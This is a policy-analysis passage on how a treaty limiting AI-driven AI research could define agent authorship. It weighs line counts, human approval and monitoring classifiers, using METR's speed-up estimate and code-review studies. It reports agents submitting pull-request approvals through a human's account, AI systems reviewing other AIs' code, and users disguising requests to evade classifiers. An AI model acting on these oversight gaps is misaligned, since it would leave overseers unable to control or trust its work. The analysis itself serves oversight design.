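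Data is harder to review than code. A better set of training problems can improve a model without any new algorithm, and Scher acknowledges that an agreement may struggle to define an improvement in data. The geometry filter, for example, only removes problems. One solution Scher mentions is to limit the amount of AI-generated text in the training data, using software to detect it. The rule would then depend on authorship, which it was designed to avoid. Inspectors would have to decide whether a geometry problem counts as AI-generated if a person wrote it and a model reworded it.

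### Restricting what models may do

A treaty could also regulate the models rather than the code. Inspectors would use classifiers to examine all of a model's inputs and outputs, including its tool use, and flag restricted research. The classifiers might flag a researcher who asked an agent to write the filter, but would not flag one who wrote it by hand.

AI companies already run classifiers to detect other forbidden uses, such as help with weapons. Scher expects it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list, but very difficult to prove to outsiders that the monitoring covers everything. Users can disguise their requests, and running a model takes relatively few chips, so the monitoring would have to reach nearly all the chips that could run a capable model.

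Anthropic already has a rule of this kind, described in a document it published in June about the risks and abilities of two new Claude models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Because recent models can accelerate their own development, the company limits how effectively Claude helps with requests aimed at building frontier language models, such as those about large-scale training systems or chip design. The restriction seems to be aimed at competitors, since Anthropic's own researchers use Claude for this work every day. A treaty would have to restrict those researchers too.

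Inspectors would have less to monitor if chips could run only approved models. Scher prefers a list of permitted models to a list of banned ones, because nobody can reliably show that a model can't do restricted research. The chips would have to prove which model they were running, and the closest existing technology, copy-protection software for films and music, has a poor record.

The most ambitious option is to prevent anyone from creating models that can do AI research. Scher suggests capping code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. A laboratory with one trillion tokens of code (a token is a word or part of a word) could meet the cap without removing any code, by adding 19 trillion tokens of other text. The draft agreement would partly close this loophole, because its limit on computation also limits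 how much text a laboratory can use. The test scores are less dependable, since a model may have abilities that the testers fail to bring out.

This option would have been more useful a few years ago. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement around controls on training, and wrote that as of August 2025 it was not obvious that using existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. Governments could still stop laboratories from training better models, but they would also have to control the use of current ones, which are easy to copy.

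Capable models also make secret research easier. Scher notes that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two well-known models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, too few for any known method to detect reliably. A covert project would once have had to recruit some of the world's few frontier researchers, any of whom might report it, but with a good enough model it would need only the chips. But Scher also points out that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way.

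### Measuring the speed-up

Much of the case for a limit concerns speed, so a treaty could limit speed directly. For example, it could forbid a laboratory from using AI to more than double its pace of research. Agents could write any amount of code as long as progress stayed below the limit, and inspectors would measure how fast the models improved.

The fullest attempt at such a measurement is an assessment of Anthropic that METR, an AI evaluation group, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about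 twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

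METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI alone raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, and Anthropic would be just within a limit of two. But the figure would be about 1.2 if the true acceleration was 1.3, and 2.6 if it was 3, so an inspector with this evidence could not say whether the company had broken the law.

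Small differences would then matter a great deal. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. It described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

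Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

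A treaty could give inspectors a right to all this evidence. But Anthropic's reason for the redactions would apply more strongly to a report that went to other governments, so member states might have to accept a figure they couldn't verify.

### From eight times the code to a speed-up

The amount of code a laboratory merges is easier to observe than the progress of its models. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to calculate that progress from the amount of merged code. He asked what the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic implied about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output.

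Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains uplift with a thought experiment. An uplift of four means Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them all and have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings.

Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

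research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, so the uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.83. Kwa acknowledges that the result is sensitive to β. The uplift would be about 1.9 if researchers had spent 30 per cent of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70 per cent.

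The formula also assumes how far code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and writing, but this assumption hardly affects the result. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers with fast coding tools will soon have all the code they need and move to other tasks. To merge eight times as much code in the little time they still spend coding, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, and the time they save is valuable. If the two are good substitutes, researchers will spend most of their day coding, so a speed-up of about five explains the eightfold rise. The uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases. This is partly luck, because the effect of substitution almost cancels out when the amount of code rises by a factor close to 7.4, as it does here.

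Other assumptions matter more. The table shows how Kwa varies them.

| Assumptions | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before, and AI helps only with code | 2.83 |
| As above, but AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.22 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| As in the previous row, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.84 to 2.08 |

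The 1.83 figure comes from an early-2025 trial and is very uncertain. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, but his colleague Nate Rush thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. Rush suggests AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it might have very little value. The real increase in code would then be around 2.5 times, and Kwa's first formula would give an uplift of only 1.6.

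Researcher uplift also differs from the speed of research, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 would multiply the pace by only 1.77. To double the pace, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which Kwa thinks would basically require it to automate more than 90 per cent of coding. A treaty that allowed AI to no more than double the pace of research could therefore permit almost complete automation of a laboratory's code. A laboratory that tripled its computing power each year would multiply its research inputs by about 1.6 a year with no help from AI.

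Researchers' answers would be unreliable if inspectors asked how much faster they work with AI. In the same early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

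### Why authorship is hard to avoid

Rules about content work best when a treaty bans a method for everyone. Brakel and AI Safety Connect asked for a narrower limit on recursive self-improvement. If people may write the geometry filter but agents may not, reading the filter won't show who wrote it, because a person and an agent could write identical code.

Monitoring the models separates human from agent research, but it still requires determining who did the work, using the transcript instead of the repository. If the researcher describes the filter exactly and asks the model to type it, the classifier needs a definition to distinguish automated research from a person using a tool. A ban on any use of AI would remove the need for that definition, but it would also forbid her to ask a chatbot for the name of a function. Any more permissive rule requires a scale of involvement, such as the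 automation levels.

Lorica raised the same difficulty in response to METR's findings, asking what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Jackson also addresses it in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which discusses how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The paper is part of the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. The initiative's team reports broad agreement that systems capable of self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what form it should take.

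The draft agreement could include a test of authorship for its controlled class of research. It could let people carry out that research while limiting the part that agents play, and the drafters would then have to define an agent's work. They would not need the definition for other research, and inspectors could enforce the prohibitions without asking who wrote the code.

A speed limit is difficult for a different reason: it needs a baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but the company's researchers were already using AI then, and had a coding agent for the last eight months. The comparison leaves out any speed-up that AI had already produced. METR also warns that progress in those months may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. A laboratory founded this year would have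 no earlier rate to compare with.

To isolate the effect of AI, an inspector would need to know how fast the same people would have worked without it, but the repository shows only their work with it. The usual solution is an experiment in which randomly chosen developers work without AI. According to Kwa, METR wanted to run a new one but couldn't because developers were too reluctant to give up their tools.

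## Whether human approval makes a change human work

When an agent writes a change and a person approves it, the agent gets credit under a line count, and whoever is responsible for the change gets credit under the responsible-human rule. Under attribution by decision, credit depends on what the approver did. Accepting the work is a planning decision because it settles what counts as done, but only if the approver made a real choice.

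If any approval makes a change human work, a laboratory can turn all its agents' work into human work by paying people to click a button. But a definition that never counts approval gives a researcher no credit for an agent's filter, even if they spent a day testing it and sent back two bad versions before approving the third.

### What an approval has to involve

An approval is a decision if the approver understands the change, has an alternative to accepting it, and sometimes refuses.

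A colleague can understand the geometry filter without reading every line. Before approving it, she should be able to explain what it removes, why that might help, and what would go wrong if the similarity setting were too low. Knowing only that the tests passed is not enough. If she confirms that the filter removes duplicates correctly but doesn't know whether duplicates were hurting the model, her approval covers the code but not the research.

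A reviewer has an alternative if she could, in practice, reject the change, ask for a different one or leave things as they were. A reviewer with forty changes waiting and a manager who counts merges is allowed to refuse, but she will be worse off if she does.

A careful reviewer may accept ten good changes in a row, so it takes many reviews to judge whether someone refuses bad ones. Suppose 4 per cent of an agent's changes have serious faults and a reviewer refuses 1 per cent of all its changes. Even if every change she refused was faulty, she approved three-quarters of the faulty changes.

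If the filter was the agent's idea, a colleague whose approval meets all these conditions has selected the research but did not propose it.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using the company's records of 196,212 pull requests and of each developer's use of AI tools. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was opening about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored.

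The company then had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
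| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Throughout the study, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically. If a treaty counted any change a human reviewed as human work, about two-thirds of the company's changes would qualify at the end of the study, compared with about a fifth if the reviewer had to write a comment.

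An approval without comments can still reflect a real review. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss many defects. But it is weak evidence that people were making the decisions, because good agent-written code would rarely need undoing even if nobody had read it.

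Reviewers seem to have been at least as careful with AI code as with other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-authored ones also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merge. Human review in general declined as volume grew.

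These figures describe the reviewer, who is the second person to look at a change. The developer who ran the agent may have tested its work thoroughly before opening the pull request, and the company's review records would not show it. The responsible-human rule relies mainly on this developer, so its defenders could fairly reply that He and colleagues should have measured the developer's checking instead of the reviewer's.

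### What reviewers report and what they do

Reviewers describe themselves as stricter with AI code than with human code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, each person answered the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. If part of a change was probably fine but they had no time to verify it, 43.9 per cent said they would block AI-authored code until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4 per cent for human-authored code. For AI code, 55.2 per cent said that what most often satisfies them is being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. Only 28.5 per cent gave that answer for human code, and more relied on tests.

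Someone who really worked this way would meet the conditions for a substantive approval, but these are self-reported habits. In an experiment described by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, varying the code's complexity and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. So reviewers may be least reliable on the changes that are hardest to understand, which in a laboratory could include many of the important ones.

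*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in the average GitHub project, 34.5 per cent of agents' pull requests were merged with no human review, against 30.5 per cent of people's. The small gap suggests that the habit of skipping review largely predates agents. The gap was larger for review comments: 50.2 per cent of agents' pull requests received none, compared with 37.9 per cent of people's. The reviews of agents' work were also less independent of its author.

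Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, cites a bleaker figure from a study by Duma and colleagues, in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. Part of the disagreement may come from averaging by project, which gives a project with five agent pull requests as much weight as one with five thousand.

Many approvals are also quick. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software run faster. Half of the successful ones were merged within 1.2 hours, and a quarter within about six minutes. Six minutes is enough to understand a small fix, and someone may have watched the agent write it. But six minutes is rarely enough to check that a program has become faster, which usually requires running it several times before and after the change.

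### How often people refuse

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8 per cent of agents' pull requests and 91.0 per cent of people's, with no significant difference in the time to merge. Projects therefore turned down agents' pull requests at nearly twice the rate of people's.

But projects sometimes close pull requests for reasons other than the quality of the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejections by hand. It found a visible technical failure in 35.7 per cent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2 per cent had causes unrelated to the agent's performance, and 33.1 per cent had no visible reason. In the earlier study, projects turned down 16.2 per cent of pull requests. If the same proportions applied there, about 6 per cent of all pull requests in that study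 would have been rejected for a visible technical failure. This is a rough estimate because the two samples differ.

Sometimes no person rejected the change. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 37 per cent of the 480 rejections came within a day and with no comment from anyone. The agent Devin closed 37 of its own pull requests with a standard message about inactivity, and 26 of those contained no human text. A treaty that used the rejection rate as proof of human judgement would count these rejections as human decisions.

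### Review as a bottleneck in the laboratories

The AI companies have more code to review than the firm that He and colleagues studied, and they have changed their methods accordingly. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that once most developers were running several agents at a time, the team could only move as fast as people could review code. According to Manji, Anthropic reports merging more than 30,000 changes a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 625 people.

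Anthropic sorts its code by risk and keeps human review for regulated or truly critical parts. Several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, check every pull request. When Claude approves a change, the company logs the reasons, and people later examine a sample weighted towards risky changes. This goes further than the customer review tool described in Anthropic's March 2026 post *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, where approval was "still a human call".

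At least one OpenAI team has moved the same way. According to OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, the team's engineers describe tasks and agents open the pull requests. Human review is optional, and agents do almost all the reviewing.

The companies argue that people still make decisions, but about different things. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* advises reviewers to judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable, and to leave the line-by-line reading to Claude. This could be an improvement for a treaty about research. A colleague who asks whether the geometry filter is worth having is closer to making a planning decision than one who corrects its variable names. But that question takes time to answer properly, and a reviewer can easily give a quick yes to "does this match the plan?"

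People may also do more while the agent is working than when they approve the result. OpenAI found that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In those sessions somebody noticed a problem or changed the direction, which is better evidence of human judgement than approval at the end. But OpenAI's research organisation now runs 3.1 working days of agent effort for each day of human labour, so nobody can follow all of it closely.

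### When one agent reviews another

Suppose one agent writes the geometry filter, another reviews it and recommends approval, and the researcher clicks to merge. Even if every step is done well, she may have very little to decide.

Manji describes such a company, Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers that makes software for analysing credit. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote code, while another reviewed pull requests and submitted approvals through Manji's GitHub account. From 3 October 2026, the company's settings blocked any merge into the main branch without approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges in the following two weeks met this rule. For 71 of them, or 27 per cent, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted as Manji. Manji had made some of these decisions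 and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which were which.

The other two engineers also relied on agents for their approvals, at least in part. One of them told Manji that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post. In one substantive review, this engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs even though the automatic checks had passed, and the fault was fixed before the merge.

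The same engineer approved two other pull requests on condition that someone first fix a figure that could mislead users. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

Manji's study also casts doubt on written comments as evidence of careful review. An engineer approved eight linked pull requests in ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. If agents drafted those reviews, as they usually did for one engineer, the text shows little about how closely a person looked. Agents could also have drafted some of the comments that He and colleagues counted as human.

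GitHub now supports such arrangements. In *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), GitHub announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the number a repository requires, if an administrator allows it. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. By contrast, an older safeguard described in GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* prevented the person who gave Copilot a task from supplying the required approval for the result, so somebody else had to review it.

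AI reviewers find real problems. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. But a review that finds no problems is only weak evidence that there are none. OpenAI, which automatically reviews every pull request inside the company, tuned its reviewer to raise fewer false alarms and accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs, because engineers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Manji points out that a person who checks only an agent's findings may miss the same problems the agent missed.

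Clinton's remedy is to use several reviewers with separate contexts, which he says do not share biases. This should help with mistakes that come from one long conversation, but probably less with mistakes that versions of Claude share because of their training.

If the researcher has tested the reviewing agent and knows what it tends to miss, she can sensibly rely on it when she clicks to approve. But relying on it is one decision about how to work, which may cover a thousand changes, and it doesn't make her the person who chose each of them.

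### The defence of approval

The best argument for letting approval transfer authorship is that human organisations already work this way. The head of a research group gets credit for experiments that students ran and code that she never read. Managers answer for their departments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse, although he had delegated its cleaning to others. If people can take responsibility for the work of a large staff, it seems arbitrary to say they can't take it for the work of agents. Holding people liable for agents' work also gives them a reason to check it.

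However, people are often liable because they failed to decide anything. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The engineering firm had approved drawings with a changed connection that doubled the load on a critical joint, and nobody had calculated whether the joint would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible. Their approval made them answerable for the new design, but it would be odd to call the change a product of their judgement.

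Rules about credit can be stricter than the defence suggests. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose criteria many medical journals use, requires each author to have contributed substantially to the work itself, for example to its design or to the interpretation of the data. It does not accept general supervision of a research group as sufficient.

When the head of a group approves her staff's code without reading it, a student has usually read it, and someone in the group can explain why the experiment took the form it did. When she approves an agent's code, there may be no person who understands it. This more basic difference between staff and agents hardly matters for deciding whom to punish or promote, but for a treaty meant to keep people involved in research, it matters more than anything else about the approval.

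The defence therefore supports making a named person liable for every change, but it gives little reason to treat the change as human research on that ground alone.

### Telling substantive approval from nominal approval

Most of the studies above measure what appears in review records, such as comments, delays and rejections. Testing the reviewers would give better evidence. A laboratory could slip deliberately faulty changes into the review queue, with a safeguard to keep them from being used, and count how many reviewers reject them. Anthropic already runs a similar test on its AI reviewers before trusting them. Clinton says that staff try to get malicious changes past them. The table lists this test and some others.

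| What to examine | Suggests that approval is substantive | Suggests that it is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately faulty changes | Reviewers stop most of them | Most go through |
| Questions to the approver a few days later | She can explain the change and what else was possible | She remembers only that the checks passed |
| Refusals over time | They rise when the agents' work gets worse | They stay the same whatever the quality |
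| Time spent | It grows with the difficulty of the change | It is a minute or two for everything |
| What happens after an objection | The change is fixed or dropped | It is merged anyway |
| Faults that an AI reviewer missed | People find some of them | People only repeat the AI's findings |

No single result would be conclusive. An expert may approve a change in a minute because she has been discussing it all week, and a reviewer who rejects nothing may be working with a very good agent. Including faulty changes helps to distinguish careful review from automatic approval, because the experimenter knows the right answer. The experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closest to this test so far, and the developers who took part did worse as the code became more complex.

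A treaty could use such results to decide which approvals count as human decisions. A team's approvals could count if its reviewers regularly caught planted faults, and otherwise the changes would remain the agents' work. The test would need to include bugs and also faults of research judgement, such as testing a filter that works perfectly on the wrong questions. Faults of judgement are harder to plant, because experts may disagree about whether they are faults.

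## Whether the choice of unit changes what a treaty forbids

A treaty would apply to everything a laboratory merges, and the definitions classify much of it differently. To compare the definitions, this section uses a fictional week in which a laboratory merges four changes, each as a single commit.

Change A is the geometry filter. The researcher decided to write it and typed it with autocomplete, which supplied 80 of its 200 lines.

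Change B is a program that compares the scores of two models. The researcher chose the task and an agent drafted the code. She then rewrote 150 of the 1,000 lines.

Change C alters how the model learns. An agent proposed showing the model more hard problems as its scores improve, and wrote the 40 lines that do this. A colleague approved the change.

Change D is a refactoring. At the researcher's request, an agent split up an old 3,000-line file that people had written. The code does exactly what it did before.

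| Change | Lines | Lines from AI | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, geometry filter | 200 | 80 | Researcher |
| B, comparison program | 1,000 | 850 | Researcher |
| C, new training method | 40 | 40 | Agent |
| D, old file split up | 3,000 | 3,000, if moving a line counts as writing it | Researcher |
| Total | 4,240 | 3,970 | |

Counted by line, the AI share is 3,970 of 4,240, or 94 per cent. If the count leaves out the 3,000 refactored lines, the share is 970 of 1,240, or 78 per cent. If it includes them but credits them to the people who first wrote them, the share is 970 of 4,240, or 23 per cent. These figures include the 80 lines from autocomplete. For agents alone, the first two shares would be 92 and 72 per cent.

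Measured by commit, the AI share is four of four if any use of AI counts. It is three of four if an agent must have written most of the lines, which excludes only the filter. It is zero under the responsible-human rule, because an employee answers for each change.

If we count planning decisions, the agent's share is one of four, because the agent chose what to try in C and the researcher chose in the other three changes. C makes up less than 1 per cent of the week's lines, so a line count would hardly differ if the agent had never proposed it.

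### A clause for each definition

Brakel's demand for a limit on recursive self-improvement doesn't name a unit, so a drafter could turn it into any of the clauses below.

| Definition | Clause | Changes it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Line | No laboratory may merge a line of code that an AI agent wrote and no person has rewritten. | B, C and D |
| Commit, any AI involvement | No laboratory may merge a change that an AI system helped to make. | A, B, C and D |
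| Commit, mostly the agent's | No laboratory may merge a change if an AI agent wrote most of its lines. | B, C and D |
| Commit, responsible human | No laboratory may merge a change unless a named employee takes responsibility for it. | None |
| Decision | No laboratory may adopt a change to its training methods that an AI agent proposed. | C |
| Content, whoever the author | No laboratory may develop a training method that makes general-purpose models more capable. | C, and possibly A |

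The line clause and the "mostly the agent's" clause forbid the same three changes this week, but they would differ on a change to which an agent contributed less. If the 80 autocompleted lines in the filter had come from an agent instead, the line clause would forbid those lines, while the "mostly the agent's" clause would allow the whole filter. Both clauses would allow the refactoring if moved lines kept their original author under the treaty.

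Because of the word "proposed", the decision clause forbids C even if the colleague spent a day testing the new method and understood it completely. Oddly, once the researcher has read the agent's idea, she can't use it, even if she would have thought of it herself a month later. A milder clause would forbid only changes that an agent both proposed and selected. C would then be legal only if the colleague's approval was a real choice rather than a formality.

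If drafters instead used Epoch AI's scale of automation levels and forbade agents to lead a task, the clause would forbid the harmless refactoring along with C, the important change. Both are at least at level 4, where AI leads. The refactoring is at that level because the researcher asked for a tidier file and the agent did the rest.

Limiting the clause to certain kinds of task would remedy this. Epoch AI groups its tasks into six categories, which OpenAI lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources, while "design" covers research ideas and engineering specifications. A ban on agents leading tasks in these two categories would forbid C but allow the refactoring, which belongs under "build".

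The content clause ignores authorship, so it serves as a comparison. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter than the version by Scher and colleagues. It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI development more efficient. It sets no minimum size for the improvement, so it would cover C even if the gain were slight and a person had proposed it.

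### Slowing the pace of research

The warning in the AI company staff's July statement, reported by Fortune, combines three worries that each call for a different treaty clause: that research is moving too fast, that people no longer direct it, and that nobody can follow what is happening.

To slow research, a treaty has to take away some of the time that agents save. In the invented week, most of that saving probably came from B and D. A person could type C's 40 lines in an hour, and without the agent's idea, the researcher would have others to test. The decision clause would forbid C but let her hand nearly everything else to agents.

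A test at Anthropic shows how much agents can speed up code when people still set the goals. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

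In the other example, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause, an obscure debugging option, in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

A person chose the problem in both cases, so a ban on agents' research proposals would probably allow both. The line clause would stop a laboratory from merging the faster training code, but it would not cover the agent's work on the crashes, because the agent found the fault and a person could then change the setting by hand. Only a ban on any AI involvement would clearly cover both, provided its wording extended to work that never becomes a merged change.

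A cap on lines might also slow research less than it appears to. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on software releases. If many of the extra lines contribute little, a laboratory could cut those first and lose hardly any speed.

Laboratories can also redirect their resources to whatever a rule still permits. In August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI was responding to its own temporary rule, and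 it reallocated chips rather than agents' time. Still, a laboratory that couldn't use agents' proposals would presumably have its agents work on employees' proposals instead.

A clause that slows research therefore has to cover most of what agents do, including execution. Of the authorship rules, the ban on any AI involvement comes closest, and the line clause is a rougher substitute. The alternative is to measure the pace of research directly, as Anthropic does in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company crosses it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks Anthropic has already crossed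 this threshold, while Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" it. So even a rule that doesn't depend on authorship can leave room for dispute about whether a company has crossed the threshold.

### Keeping people in charge of its direction

If the main concern is the "human direction" demanded in the statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the decision clause fits best, because C is the only one of the four changes that an agent directed.

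The line clause fits badly because it forbids B and D, although the researcher chose both, and would allow C if the colleague retyped the 40 lines. The responsible-human clause would allow C even more easily, because the colleague would only have to sign.

Measures based on volume have the same weakness even when they concern planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens. This is some evidence that researchers mostly use agents for other work, but it does not show that people do nearly all the planning, because plans are short. The agent could have proposed C in a paragraph. A better measure would compare the plans agents made with the plans people made, as Anthropic did when it sorted the decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions.

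Negotiators have struggled with a similar requirement for autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reports that a UN group of experts completed several readings of a draft text in 2025. States had not agreed on a definition of the weapons, and they paid particular attention to the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". A flexible phrase like this can cover many situations and may be easier for states to accept. In a treaty on AI research, though, it would let each laboratory argue that a two-minute approval of C was appropriate in context. The decision clause is narrower, but it specifies the choice a person must make.

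The clause would also permit most of a laboratory's work. A government that doesn't mind fast research, as long as people choose its direction, could accept all of the week's work except C, but one that wants research to slow down would find the clause far too weak.

### Keeping the work open to inspection

For inspection, outsiders must be able to find out what changed, what part an agent played and why. AI Safety Connect wants independent auditors to set the scope of their own tests and investigations and to publish what they find. The government leaders also want evaluators to have enough access to assess risks. A laboratory could meet both demands and still make all four changes if it kept a record of them.

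A suitable clause would impose a duty instead of a ban: "A laboratory must label every merged change in which an AI agent took part, and keep the agent's instructions and the reasons for the change." This clause would apply to B, C and D. The commit is a convenient unit because one label and one set of reasons can cover the whole change. For B, a line record would also help by showing which 150 lines the researcher rewrote.

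The refactoring is the least important change for research direction, but it could take an inspector the most time. If an inspector reads 500 lines an hour, checking D takes six hours and checking C takes about five minutes. An agent that moves 3,000 lines might also alter one of them, by mistake or deliberately, and a reviewer who trusts the word "refactoring" may never notice. A treaty could sensibly exclude refactored lines from a cap on agents' work, but it should still require a record of them.

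The purposes can also conflict, because staff have a reason to leave off a label that counts towards a ban, but a label with no penalty does not slow research. A treaty could separate the two purposes by requiring a label on all work by agents and forbidding only a few kinds of it.

Anthropic already separates its public measurements in a similar way. Its automation index corresponds roughly to direction, its oversight measures to inspection, and its computing power figures to the resources behind the pace of research. A laboratory could do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, agents might lead half the research while inspectors could see everything the agents did.

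### What bulk code does to a percentage

Unlike the clauses above, a cap on the share of agents' work lets the laboratory choose which changes to give up, because it forbids no particular change. Suppose a treaty allows no more than 80 per cent of merged lines to come from AI. The invented week, at 94 per cent, breaks the rule. If the laboratory postpones the refactoring, the share falls to 78 per cent and the week is legal, even with C included. If it gives up C instead, the share is still 94 per cent (3,930 of 4,200 lines), and the week still breaks the rule.

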